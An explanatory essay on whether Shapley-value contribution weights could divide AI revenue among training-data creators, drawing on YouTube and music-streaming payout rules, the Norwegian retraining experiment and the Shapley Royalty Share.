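# Sharing AI revenue with the creators of training data: could Shapley-type contribution weights work for frontier models?

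## The two divisions to be made and the Shapley value

Under revenue sharing for training data, an AI developer would put part of the revenue from its generative model into a pool and divide it among the creators whose writing, pictures, music or code helped to train the model. Where a publisher or record label owns the rights to a work, the money might go to that rightsholder instead. YouTube already pays video creators in roughly this way. Whether developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their day) could do the same depends largely on whether anyone can work out how much each creator's data contributed.

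The scheme needs two divisions of money, which are easy to run together. One splits revenue between the developer and the creators as a group. Its result is the pool share, written β: the pool as a fraction of revenue. The other splits the pool among the creators and gives each a contribution weight, w, the fraction of the pool that goes to that creator. So:

payment to a creator = β × revenue × w

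If a developer has revenue of $1 billion, β is 10% and a creator's weight is one in ten thousand, the pool is $100 million and the creator receives $10,000. Doubling β or the weight would double the creator's payment, but the extra money would come from the developer if β rose and from other creators if the weight rose.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, separate the two divisions. They propose that the data owners collectively receive a share β, between 0 and 1, which a formula then divides among them, while the developer keeps the rest. They leave the choice of β mostly to the developer, but also sketch a way to derive it by treating the developer as one more contributor. The data owners' weights alone cannot determine β, because the developer supplies chips, engineers and capital. Knowing that a medical archive improved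 a model twice as much as a law archive does not show what those other inputs were worth.

### Why a model has no view count

Video platforms can use pro rata division, which shares a pool in proportion to some counted quantity, because each view is of one video from one known account. Training leaves no such record. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes the process for language models. A neural network starts as a general structure plus billions of random numbers, its parameters (also called "weights", but unrelated to contribution weights). The training program feeds in a passage, compares the network's prediction of each next word or word-piece with the one that follows, and adjusts the parameters to make the correct one slightly more likely. It then repeats this with the next batch. In the Office's example, a line from *Pride and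 Prejudice* makes "people" slightly more likely after "there are few". Any other text with that phrase does the same, and the final parameters don't record whose texts changed them.

When someone later asks the model a question, it computes its answer from all its parameters or, in some designs, from large blocks of them. No single event corresponds to someone viewing one work, which is why Wang and colleagues think the platforms' pro rata methods do not carry over to AI models.

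Memorisation is a partial exception. The patterns a model learns range from very abstract to very specific, and the most specific are the training text itself. If a model outputs a song lyric word for word, the source is clear. The U.S. Copyright Office cites research that found one language model had memorised at least 1% of its training set of more than 200 million documents. Still, a scheme that paid only for verbatim output would not cover most of what people use these models for.

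The stage of training in which a work is used also matters. In pretraining, the long first stage, the network learns to predict a huge corpus and acquires most of its command of language and general knowledge. Post-training uses smaller and more carefully chosen data to make the model follow instructions, summarise, write code or behave as its developer wants. The Office warns that these labels are loose, because developers run several stages with different data and other companies may train the model further. Perplexity and Nvidia, for instance, trained new models from the parameters of Meta's Llama 3. A book can therefore help to earn revenue for a company that never collected it, so the designers of a sharing scheme have to decide whose revenue counts.

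Retrieval is different in kind because the system fetches documents while it is writing an answer. In the Office's example, a user asks which show won the Outstanding Drama award at the 2024 Emmys. The assistant Claude writes search queries, a search engine returns articles from CBS, Billboard and others, and Claude answers with their full text added to its prompt. The operator knows exactly which documents went in and can count them. But a count may not be enough to set each creator's share, since five articles may all report the same winner. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) therefore treats the creators whose works are in the model's context window (the text available to it as it writes) as joint producers, and looks for a division that takes account of what each subset of them could have produced alone.

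### The Shapley value

Since there are no uses to count, the alternative is to ask how the model would have turned out without a given creator's data. In cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with dividing joint gains, a coalition would be any subset of the data owners. The utility function, v, assigns a score to the model that each coalition's data would produce. The marginal contribution of owner i to a coalition S is the change in that score when i joins, v(S with i) − v(S).

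Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, were among the first to apply these ideas to training data. They argue that the value of data depends on the learning algorithm, the score used to judge the result, and what other data is already there. In their medical example, a patient's record may be worth one amount to a model that predicts whether people will develop heart disease and another to a model that predicts the age at which they do.

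For payment, the natural utility would be the revenue a coalition's model would earn. Nobody knows that revenue for a model that was never built, so researchers use a substitute, such as test accuracy or, in the proposal by Wang and colleagues, the likelihood that the coalition's model would have produced a given output.

A marginal contribution also depends on who joined earlier. The first medical textbook teaches a model a great deal and the fiftieth rather little. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way round this in 1953: average the owner's marginal contribution over every order in which the owners could join. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the result as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. For n owners, the Shapley value of owner i is

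φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of owners in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Dividing φ(i) by v(N), the utility of the model trained on everyone's data, turns it into a contribution weight.

The reason to use this formula over others is a uniqueness theorem. The formula is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms, and each axiom has implications for payment.

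Efficiency requires the owners' values to add up to v(N), so the developer must pay out exactly the whole pool. This is a weak requirement when the pool is fixed in advance, because any list of positive scores can be rescaled to add up to it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency loses its meaning when utility is a likelihood and only the ratios between owners matter. They suggest that semivalues, a wider family of rules that does not require efficiency, might serve as well.

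Under symmetry, two owners receive the same amount if their data would make the same difference to every coalition. A national newspaper and an unknown blogger with interchangeable text are therefore paid the same, regardless of who signed first or has better lawyers.

The null player axiom gives nothing to an owner whose data doesn't change the utility of any coalition, so a developer may have copied a work and still owe its author nothing. But the data must make no difference to small coalitions as well as large ones, so the axiom doesn't cover a duplicate of someone else's useful text. Some data lowers a model's score, which makes its owner's value negative. Since no scheme is likely to charge creators, Wang and colleagues replace negative values with zero before computing shares.

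Linearity means that when utility is a sum of parts, each owner's value is the sum of that owner's values for the parts. A developer that sells a medical assistant and a legal one could calculate payments for each product separately and add them. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) points out a related consequence, that doubling the utility metric doubles every score.

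Not everyone accepts all four. According to *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024), Kwon and Zou hold that valuing data does not require efficiency, and Yan and Procaccia regard linearity as mainly a technical requirement with no natural interpretation in machine learning. Symmetry and the null player condition have firmer support, but they do not single out the Shapley value on their own, so anyone who calls it *the* fair division also has to defend efficiency and linearity. Linearity seems easier to defend for payments than for research, because a developer's revenue comes from separate products and customers.

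### Three owners, two of them with the same texts

Suppose that A and B hold the same collection of medical texts and C holds case law. A model trained on A's data scores 60. So does a model trained on B's, and so does one trained on both, because the second copy adds nothing. C's data alone gives 30. Case law with either medical collection gives 90, and all three together also give 90. The owners can join in six orders:

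| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Each owner has a weight of one third, so a pool of $90 million would pay $30 million to each. The formula gives the same result. A adds 60 when it joins first, which has a weight of 1/3, and 60 when only C is already in, which has a weight of 1/6. It adds nothing when B is already in, so its Shapley value is 20 + 10 = 30.

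The same result follows from the axioms without listing any orders. Split the utility into a medical part worth 60 and a legal part worth 30. In the medical part, C is a null player and A and B are symmetric, so by efficiency A and B get 30 each. In the legal part, A and B are null players, so C gets 30. By linearity, each player's total is the sum of its shares in the two parts, which is 30 for each of them. The general uniqueness proof similarly splits any utility function into simple pieces for which the first three axioms determine the shares, then adds up the results.

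The leave-one-out score, which takes less computation, is the utility lost when one owner's data is removed from the full training set. For A this is 90 − 90 = 0, because B's copy remains. B also scores zero, and C scores 30. Yet removing both A's and B's data would reduce utility from 90 to 30. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a payment rule of this type, which multiplies the budget by the leave-one-out score and divides by total utility. Here it would pay C a third of the budget and leave the rest unspent. Rescaling the scores to spend the full budget would give all of it to C.

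The same problem arises outside data. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of calculus. Either Newton or Leibniz would have invented it without the other, so leave-one-out scoring gives each of them zero credit, while the Shapley value gives each half. Wang and colleagues add that with very many sources, leave-one-out scores might shrink towards zero for everybody, even without duplicates.

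Still, the zeros for A and B make some sense as a forecast of what they could charge. A developer that needs only one medical collection can play one seller off against the other until the price is close to nothing. Shapley worked through a similar case in which two people own a right glove each, one person owns a left glove, and a pair sells for $1. Competition would drive the price of right gloves to zero, but the Shapley value gives each right-glove owner about 17 cents and the left-glove owner about 67. Shapley interpreted this as some credit for the bargaining power of the side in oversupply. A pool with Shapley weights can therefore pay the owners of replaceable data more than a market would, so a developer that can buy one archive at a time has a reason to prefer the market.

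The weights in the example are also more fragile than they look. The 60 and the 30 are test points, not revenue. If lawyers brought in two thirds of the revenue, revenue-based weights would be two thirds for C and one sixth each for A and B. According to *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026), the field has not agreed on a fair metric or on how to convert one into money. Copying can also change the weights. If A registered the same texts again under a second name, three apparent owners would share the medical 60, and A would collect 40 to B's 20. The number of coalitions also grows quickly. Three owners form eight, counting the empty one, and twenty form more than a million, and in principle each coalition requires training a separate model. Wang and colleagues expect their version to work best with a handful of owners.

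### The idea of fairness in the axioms

Philosophers would discuss all this under desert, the idea that people should receive what they deserve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice*, desert theories differ mainly in what they take as the basis for deserving. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates accounts that reward effort from accounts that reward performance, which can include what a person contributes to a group. The Shapley axioms belong with the accounts that reward performance.

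Effort therefore doesn't affect the payments. B may have spent ten years transcribing the medical texts that A scanned in a week, and each still receives 30. Anagnostides and colleagues defend making payments independent of creators' costs on practical grounds, because a platform cannot observe what a work cost to make. The effect of luck is harder to defend. A would have received 60 if B had never existed, so A's income halves because of something A neither did nor could prevent. Luck egalitarians, who think people should not end up worse off through circumstances beyond their control, would object to that. Need doesn't affect the payments either. A poet behind on the rent and a media conglomerate receive the same amount if their data is interchangeable, whereas under a welfare-based principle the division would depend on what the money does for each of them.

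The Shapley value also leaves out consent. The value v(S) depends on what the data does for the model, so it is the same whether the owner licensed the work or the developer took it over the owner's objection. The U.S. Copyright Office opens its report by asking whether training requires copyright owners' consent or compensation. Contribution weights bear only on compensation, and they assign a payment even to someone who wanted to stay out of the training set altogether.

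The weights measure what the developer's model gains from a creator's work, which may be far from what the creator loses. Two illustrators whose pictures improve an image model equally would receive equal sums, even if one has lost most of her commissions to it and the other makes a living from teaching. The Office records the fear that artists' entire bodies of work will be used against their will to produce content that competes with them. Compensation for that would have to start from lost sales, which could be large even for an illustrator whose marginal contribution is close to zero because the model can learn the same style from thousands of other pictures.

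## Records of video and music platforms that share revenue

Proposals to share AI revenue tend to begin with the example of YouTube. Over 3 million creators belong to the YouTube Partner Program, the contract under which YouTube shares its income. From 2022 to 2025, the company paid more than $100 billion to creators, artists and media companies, according to YouTube's *Powered by Americans. Built for Opportunity*. That averages more than $25 billion a year, although YouTube does not say how much of it went to artists and media companies.

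YouTube itself sets the pool share as a percentage in its contracts. When it needs contribution weights, it bases them on view counts or viewing time.

### How YouTube divides each kind of income

Advertising on long videos is the simplest case. An ad runs on the page of one video, so its revenue is credited to that video, and YouTube pays the channel 55% of the net revenue. If the video uses certain licensed songs, its creator can split the revenue with the track's owners, as YouTube's *Share revenue using Creator Music* describes.

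Fan payments are just as easy to trace. Viewers can pay a channel monthly for membership perks, or pay once to have a message highlighted, and the creator receives 70% of the net revenue. Rijo (2026) reports in *YouTube news viewing passed 35 billion hours in 2025* that memberships brought creators over $1.5 billion in five years. That is about $300 million a year, or roughly 1% of YouTube's average annual payout.

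Members of YouTube Premium pay one monthly fee and see no ads, so YouTube has to pool the subscription revenue before sharing it. It puts 30% of the net revenue from Premium into one pool and 60% of the net revenue from Premium Lite, a more limited version, into another. It divides each pool according to how long members watch and how many views they generate. This includes time spent on downloaded videos and on videos playing in the background while the phone's screen is off. An older YouTube help page describes separate pools for music, divided by views, and for everything else, divided by watch time.

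| Income | Sum that YouTube assigns to a creator | Creator's part of that sum |
|---|---|---|
| Ads on long videos | Net revenue from ads on the creator's own videos | 55% |
| Ads between Shorts | A share of a national pool, by views | 45% |
| Premium | A share of 30% of net subscription revenue | 55% for long videos, 45% for Shorts |
| Premium Lite | A share of 60% of net subscription revenue | 55% for long videos, 45% for Shorts |
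| Memberships and fan payments | What fans pay the creator, net | 70% |

Makers of long YouTube videos receive 55% of a pool that holds 30% of net Premium subscription revenue, so they get at most 16.5% of that revenue. The other 70% of Premium revenue helps to cover operating costs and payments to music companies, so rightsholders of all kinds together get more than 16.5%. In its report, YouTube nevertheless says that 55% of "ad and subscription revenue" goes to creators, artists and media companies, which fits Premium only if "revenue" means the money already in the pool. The same ambiguity would matter a great deal for AI, because a promise of half the revenue would be worth far less if the developer could first deduct its large computing costs.

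### The Shorts pool, with numbers

Shorts are videos of up to three minutes that viewers swipe through in a feed. Ads run between them, so no ad belongs to any one Short. This makes Shorts a closer parallel to an AI model than long videos are.

Each month, YouTube adds up the ad revenue from the Shorts feed, takes out a part for music, and allocates the rest to creators in proportion to their views in each country. It then pays them 45% of their allocation. In YouTube's example, Shorts get 100 million views in one country in a month and bring in $100,000 of ad revenue. A fifth of the Shorts use one music track, so half of the $20,000 associated with them goes to music licensing, which leaves $90,000 for the creator pool. A creator with one million views, or 1% of the total, is allocated $900 and paid $405.

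Of the original $100,000, $10,000 goes to music licensing, YouTube keeps $49,500, and the creators together get $40,500. The creators' actual share of the pool is therefore 40.5%, and it would fall further if more of them used music.

The music deduction is a rough way to divide revenue from joint production. A Short with one track counts as two equal inputs, so half its revenue goes to music, and a Short with two tracks counts as three, so two thirds does. The Shapley value would give the same split if removing any one input would reduce the Short's revenue to zero, because the inputs would then be symmetric. But nobody checks whether this condition holds, and a song that made the video popular counts the same as one that nobody noticed. The calculation gives no credit to the owners of other borrowed material, such as film clips.

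All creators also share the cost of music. In the example, a million views of a Short bring $1,000 into the pool if it has no music and $500 if it has one track, but both creators receive $405. YouTube defends this by saying that creators can use music without worrying about earning less. It deliberately gives up paying by contribution in return for a rule that creators can follow.

YouTube pools ad revenue only where it has to. From February 1, 2027, if an advertiser targets a group of five or fewer channels, the creators will directly receive 45% of the net revenue from that ad.

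### Who qualifies and how concentrated the payments are

According to YouTube, a channel currently needs 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year or 10 million Shorts views in the past 90 days to share in ad revenue. The viewing-hour and Shorts-view requirements will double for new applicants in February 2027. The threshold for fan payments is lower, at 500 subscribers, three recent uploads, and either 3,000 hours of viewing or 3 million Shorts views. Automated systems and human reviewers also check the whole channel before accepting it.

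Existing partners also face a new minimum. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Updates Partner Program Terms & Shorts Payout Rules* (2026) reports that a channel with fewer than 10 million Shorts views over 90 days will earn nothing from the Shorts pool that month, instead of the small share it used to earn. It will still earn money from long videos. YouTube says it will offer smaller channels other incentives, such as shopping bonuses.

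Revenue from Shorts by ineligible creators stays out of the pool that eligible creators share, and goes to music licensing or to YouTube itself. YouTube may also run ads on long videos by creators outside the programme without paying them. An eligibility threshold can therefore lower the share of revenue that goes into the pool as well as change the weights.

YouTube publishes little about how unequal the payments are. In its report, the company says the number of channels earning six figures rose by more than 7% in a year, but it doesn't give the number itself. Dividing $25 billion by 3 million creators gives an average of about $8,300, but this is probably a poor guide to what a typical channel earns, because views are rarely spread evenly and some of the money goes to large companies.

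A French study of Spotify and Deezer found that the ten most popular artists accounted for 9.3% of payouts, according to Music In Africa's *Study reveals ‘limited impact’ with user-centric streaming payouts*.

### Pro rata and user-centric division in music

Most streaming services divide revenue pro rata, according to each artist's share of total streams. The main alternative is user-centric division, in which the service splits each subscriber's fee among only the artists that subscriber played. Nialler9's *new report says user centric streaming models may not be fairer* reports that Deezer supports the user-centric rule and that SoundCloud has adopted it as "Fan-Powered Royalties".

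Suppose Ann and Ben each pay $10 and the service passes all of it on to artists. Ann plays artist X 80 times and artist Y 20 times. Ben plays only artist Z, 25 times. Under pro rata division, every stream earns 16 cents, so most of Ben's money goes to artists he didn't play. Under user-centric division, all of Ben's $10 goes to Z.

The Shapley value gives a third split, which depends on why people subscribe. If a subscriber would pay as long as the service had at least one of the artists they play, either X or Y alone would have kept Ann's $10. The two artists are therefore symmetric and get $5 each.

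| Artist | Streams | Pro rata | User-centric | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | $12.80 | $8 | $5 |
| Y | 20 | $3.20 | $2 | $5 |
| Z | 25 | $4 | $10 | $10 |

The number of times Ann played each artist does not affect this calculation. If instead Ann would have subscribed for X alone but not for Y alone, X gets the whole $10 and Y gets nothing. Her streams are the same in both cases, so the service cannot tell from them which assumption is right. Even when every use is recorded, calculating Shapley weights requires information about what people would have done if some artists had been unavailable.

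No major platform appears to use Shapley weights, but economists have studied them. Gustavo Bergantiños and Juan Moreno-Ternero have analysed a Shapley rule for streaming services, and Richard Watt has used the Shapley value to study what radio stations should pay for music, a question about the pool share.

Of the two rules in use, Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero favour the user-centric one. In *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (2023) they accept that pro rata division made sense when services lacked the technology to divide revenue by each user's streams. They also report earlier findings that artists whose listeners stream a lot earn more under pro rata, as X does here, and that in some conditions both the artists and the platform can prefer it.

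Early studies disagreed about how much a switch to the user-centric rule would change payouts. In a press release, CNM (2021), the French national music centre, listed research from 2014 and 2017 and unpublished work by Deezer, Spotify and others, and warned that the results could not be compared because their methods and data differed. CNM's *Music streaming* (2021) therefore recomputed payouts with a common method. On the Spotify and Deezer data, the user-centric rule cut the top ten artists' payouts by 17.2%, from 9.3% of the total to 7.7%. Gains for lower-ranked artists were generally small.

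Adami's *Rémunération des artistes / étude user centric* (2021) gives the French performers' society's reaction to a study of user-centric division. Adami praised the study and concluded that user-centric division clearly does not improve artists' pay. Some money would move from the top ten to other artists, notably those ranked below 10,000th, but Adami considered the amounts inadequate or nil. This is discouraging for anyone who expects better weights to greatly increase small creators' pay, because a new rule still divides the same pool among a great many artists.

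### Fake views and streams

When a count determines a payment, people have a reason to inflate the count. Pro rata division is especially vulnerable to this because one account can draw money from everyone else's fees. On a service with 1,000 honest subscribers who each pay $10 and stream 500 songs, a fraudster could open one more account for $10 and have a program play the fraudster's own songs 20,000 times. Those streams would be 1/26 of the new total, so they would earn 1/26 of $10,010, or $385, before the service takes its cut. Under user-centric division, the account could earn back at most the $10 paid for it.

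*On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026) accepts that user-centric division meets formal conditions for resisting fraud that pro rata division does not. It still defends pro rata, partly because platforms can find and remove large volumes of suspicious streams without replacing the rule. YouTube similarly excludes views by click bots from the Shorts calculation, and it adjusts estimated earnings for invalid traffic twice, after a week and again in the middle of the next month. These checks do not show how much fraud goes undetected.

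Contribution weights based on training data would remove the incentive to fake views, but they could reward owners who register the same data twice.

### Proposals to carry the model over to AI

HitRecord, the online production company founded by the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, proposes payment per output in *If AI businesses use your content or data*. Each time a model produced something, the developer would work out how much revenue that output brought in and set aside part of it. The developer would then rank the training works by their importance to the output and pay the creators of the highest-ranked works most. HitRecord doesn't specify what share to set aside but offers YouTube's "half" as a benchmark. The proposal would also require creators to opt in, let them restrict how models use their work, and have outside auditors check the developer.

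HitRecord acknowledges that nobody could yet rank the inputs in this way, and regards it as the most ambitious part of the plan. The earlier step of working out the revenue from each output is also hard. Many people pay for AI by the month, not by the answer, so the revenue from one output depends on an accounting rule. Suppose two subscribers pay $20 each and half of the money goes to creators. One asks for code 1,000 times and the other asks for poems 10 times. If the developer divides the $20 pool equally over all 1,010 outputs, the works behind the ten poems earn about 20 cents. If it divides each subscriber's money separately, they earn $10. This is the dispute between pro rata and user-centric division again, and pro rata division would bring back the same kind of fraud, because a poet could subscribe and have a program request poems in the poet's own style all day.

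HitRecord also wants people to set their own prices. That seems hard to combine with a shared pool, because the ranking already determines what each work receives. Owners could perhaps use a price as a minimum and withdraw their work if it would receive less.

The benchmark of half also needs to be justified, because a YouTube creator supplies the finished video the viewer came to see, whereas the owner of training data does not supply a finished model.

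*Should ChatGPT and Bard Share Revenue with Their Data Providers?* (Zhang, 2023) starts from AdSense, the Google programme that places ads on other people's websites and pays the owners for clicks. Zhang expects prompts to replace clicks as the unit for calculating payments. A scoring system would use programs that classify text and compare its content to measure each data provider's engagement with the prompts. The developer would then share revenue according to the scores. Zhang wants the system to be almost independent of the AI model and easy to explain to data providers.

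One argument for sharing revenue is that it would help developers get training data. Zhang argues that they need more and better data than public sources provide, and that buying it outright costs too much. Buying a copy of each of the about 130 million books published since Gutenberg would cost $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion, at $10 to $20 each. OpenAI predicted $200 million of revenue from ChatGPT for 2023. Sharing revenue would let a developer pay later, and only if the product sold.

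Similarity scores are useful because an outsider could compute them without retraining the model. However, a text can resemble a prompt without having affected the model's answer. If a thousand newspapers reported the same election, all of them would score well on a question about the result, including any that the developer had left out of training. A mathematics textbook, on the other hand, might have improved the model's reasoning about a legal contract while sharing almost no words with it.

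*Computational Copyright* proposes a royalty model for AI-generated music, adapted from those of Spotify and YouTube. It uses data attribution, which estimates how training data affected a model or its output, to link a generated piece to influential songs in the training set. Attribution scores replace stream counts, so the royalties can be only as accurate as the attribution.

### Which of the platforms' conditions a trained model lacks

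YouTube's payments depend on a contract, a known uploader, a count of uses and, for long videos, revenue that can be attributed to a particular video. A trained model often lacks all four, but some are easier to replace than others.

Developers could get contracts by asking creators to opt in, as HitRecord proposes, but that would not settle what developers owe for works they have already used. Identifying whom to pay is harder. YouTube can send money to the account attached to each paid channel, whereas a page copied from the web may have no named author or may reproduce someone else's text. YouTube has a milder version of this problem and refuses to count views of unedited clips that users copied from other people. A register of works and their owners would help AI developers identify whom to pay, at least for books, music and news.

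A platform can share revenue without tying it to individual items. YouTube Shorts and Premium pool the money first, but this works only because YouTube still knows how often people watched each video. Outside retrieval, an AI developer has no comparable count, and neither contracts nor a register would create one. The developer would have to estimate what each work contributed, and the most direct way to do that is to retrain the model without that work.

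## Experiments that retrain models without some creators' work

In late 2023, Norwegian rightsholders' organisations asked their government for compensation if AI developers trained on their books and newspapers. In response, the government commissioned an experiment, reported in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024). The National Library of Norway and two universities trained one language model without the publishers' texts and another with them, then compared the two on 28 Norwegian-language tasks.

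The model trained with the publishers' texts scored 6.7% higher, but the comparison didn't perfectly isolate the effect of those texts. That model's dataset was 42 billion words larger, and only about 26 billion of those words came from the publishers. Much of the rest was foreign-language text, which the researchers increased to keep the languages in proportion.

They also trained the first model further on nine selections of publishers' texts. Newspapers raised its average score by 6.37%, nonfiction books by 3.22%, and the two together by 6.52%. Fiction lowered it by 1.40%.

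These figures allow a small Shapley calculation if we suppose that the newspapers and the nonfiction publishers are the only two owners. Newspapers add 6.37 points if they join first and 3.30 if they join second, an average of 4.84. Nonfiction adds 3.22 if it joins first and 0.15 if it joins second, an average of 1.69. The newspapers would get 74% of the pool and the nonfiction publishers 26%. Rescaled leave-one-out scores would give nonfiction only 4%, because newspapers can provide most of the same improvement.

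The percentages are rough. Each selection got the same 10,000 steps of extra training, so a model trained on both newspapers and nonfiction spent fewer of those steps on nonfiction than one trained on nonfiction alone. The original model got no extra steps, so some of the gains may come from longer training.

The publishers' texts also mattered less when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that either more data brings diminishing returns or Mistral had already been trained on similar texts. Under either explanation, a creator's measured contribution depends on where the developer starts, and a company that builds on someone else's model could find that creators add very little.

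### The number of models

The Norwegian project trained 17 models of 7 billion parameters each, using 270,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). If fiction, nonfiction and newspapers are treated as three owners, the project covered seven of the eight possible coalitions, all except fiction with newspapers. But each "owner" is a whole branch of publishing, so the results can't be used to set payments for individual authors.

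An exact Shapley calculation needs 16 models for four owners, 32 for five and 1,048,576 for twenty. Each Norwegian model trained from scratch took about 50,000 GPU-hours, so at that rate the calculation for twenty owners would take about 52 billion GPU-hours.

The number of models doubles with each new owner. *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (Glinsky and Sokolsky, 2024) calls the growth factorial, but that is true only of the number of orders in which owners can join, which is about 2.4 quintillion for twenty owners. Many of those orders include the same coalitions, and each coalition needs only one model.

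Glinsky and Sokolsky avoid retraining by working from the user's prompt. For "an image of space shuttle, by Van Gogh", they separate the content from the style and reward the artist mainly for the style. This may work when the user names an artist, but it is less helpful for the many prompts that name nobody. It also measures the effect of the prompt's words rather than the influence of the training pictures.

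### The Shapley Royalty Share

Wang and colleagues apply the retraining test to individual outputs. They call their formula the Shapley Royalty Share. Suppose a user enters a prompt Q and the model produces a picture or text x. For each coalition S, the developer takes a model trained on that coalition's data and calculates how likely it would have been to produce the same x. The utility is

v(S) = log [ p_S(x | Q) / p_∅(x | Q) ]

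where p_∅ is the likelihood under a baseline model trained only on public-domain data. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. If the coalition's model is eight times as likely as the baseline to produce x, the utility is 3 bits. If training involves chance, the formula uses the average over repeated runs.

The baseline gives the empty coalition a utility of zero, but it doesn't change anyone's Shapley value, because marginal contributions depend only on differences. Each owner's share of the payment for x is then

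share(i) = max(φ(i), 0) / Σ max(φ(j), 0)

where φ(i) is the owner's Shapley value and the sum runs over all the owners. If three owners have values of 5, 3 and −2 bits, the third gets nothing and the others get 5/8 and 3/8.

A commercial model may produce millions of outputs a day, so Wang and colleagues suggest calculating shares for a random sample and multiplying each creator's average share by total income. This works if an output's price is unrelated to who contributed to it. Suppose nine $1 answers draw only on an encyclopedia and one $11 report draws only on a law archive. The archive's average share is 10%, so it receives $2 of the $20 total, although the report earned $11. Weighting each sampled share by the output's price would fix this.

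### Tests on painters, logos and text

Wang and colleagues tested the formula on four painters (Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt) and four brands (Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google). Each painter or brand was one owner, so each test had 16 coalitions. The owner whose style an image most resembled received the largest share, both for original works and for AI imitations. For a prompt mixing Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, the formula credited the painters whose styles went into the picture.

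Because training image models from scratch would have cost too much, the researchers adapted Stable Diffusion v1-4, an existing image generator, with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional parameters. Stable Diffusion had already been trained on a huge collection of web images and, as Glinsky and Sokolsky note, models of this kind can imitate existing artists. The baseline could therefore probably produce Van Gogh's style before the researchers trained it on the Van Gogh data. The test shows that the formula can identify whose pictures the model was trained on last, which is easier than tracing a style back through the original training.

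The language test was closer to the real problem. The researchers trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on general web text, then on combinations of five sources: PubMed abstracts, full medical papers from PubMed Central, Wikipedia, GitHub and EuroParl (European Parliament proceedings). For a medical abstract, the PubMed abstracts had the highest Shapley value, PubMed Central's was also high, and Wikipedia's was small but positive.

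EuroParl had a negative value for an English medical abstract. It contains a lot of text in other languages, and training on it made the model less likely to produce the abstract. On a Swedish speech from the European Parliament, EuroParl scored very high and the other four datasets scored close to zero. A dataset's value therefore depends on the kind of output, so EuroParl would get nothing from medical customers and most of the money from customers who wanted Swedish parliamentary text.

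The values also depended on how datasets were grouped by owner. When the researchers gave EuroParl to an owner who also held legal texts and medical grant summaries, that owner's value on the medical abstract was far higher than EuroParl's had been alone. When negative values are set to zero, an owner with both helpful and harmful data might earn more by registering them separately.

### Full payment for small contributions

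The researchers also asked for Coca-Cola and DHL logos, which were not in any of the four owners' data. The four shares were nearly equal. Wang and colleagues count this as a success because no owner gets a disproportionate payment for a logo unrelated to its own.

But the shares add up to 100% no matter how little the owners contributed. Suppose a user pays $1 for the DHL logo and the pool share is 10%. Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google would each get about 2.5 cents, the same as if all four had been indispensable. DHL would get nothing, because the formula doesn't pay for the data used to train the baseline model. That data included other brands' logos, presumably DHL's among them.

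The maths test, which used simple algebra questions, raises a similar problem. Wikipedia was the only one of the five sources with a clearly positive value. Once negative values are set to zero, it would receive nearly the whole payment, even if the model had learned most of its algebra from the web text in the baseline.

A developer could hold back part of the pool when the owners' total utility is small, but it would need to know how many dollars a bit is worth, and nobody knows this.

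### The choice of utility function

Wang and colleagues admit that log-likelihood is only a substitute for revenue. Raising the likelihood of an output from one in a thousand to one in a hundred adds as much log-likelihood as raising it from one in a hundred to one in ten, but customers might pay very different amounts for those two improvements.

The substitute also weakens the case for the Shapley value. The developer can't pay creators in bits, so it has to rescale their Shapley values into fractions of the pool. It could rescale any other rule's scores the same way, so the efficiency requirement no longer excludes those rules.

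Other researchers measure the whole model instead of single outputs. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, calculated Shapley values for 258 Post-Impressionist artists. As their utility, they used the 90th-percentile score from an automatic aesthetic rating of 50 generated images, on the theory that users keep only the best pictures. This could suit a subscription product, where the customer pays for a generally good model. But the artists with vivid colours ranked highest, so payments would depend on which styles the scoring program favours.

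The measured value of a creator's work depends on the test. In the Norwegian study, fiction lowered the model's average score but made its writing more varied, and de la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests of creative writing and understanding of plots. A novelist's work might have a negative value when the model is tested on quizzes and translation, but a positive one when it is tested on stories. A developer that chooses the benchmark therefore decides, to some extent, which creators it pays.

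### Sampling the orders

Permutation sampling reduces the number of coalitions. The developer draws a random order of the owners, starts from the baseline, and adds one owner at a time. Each step gives one marginal contribution for the owner who has just joined. After m random orders, the estimate for owner i is

φ̂(i) = (1/m) × Σ [ v(S_j with i) − v(S_j) ]

where S_j is the set of owners who came before i in the j-th order. With twenty owners, 64 orders need fewer than 1,280 models instead of 1,048,576, and some coalitions will repeat, so the developer can reuse their results.

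The estimate is right on average, but chance can give an individual owner too much or too little. In the earlier example of two identical medical collections, A adds 60 or nothing depending on the order, and its true Shapley value is 30. With 64 orders, the standard error is 3.75, so A could easily get 34 and B 26 for the same texts. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

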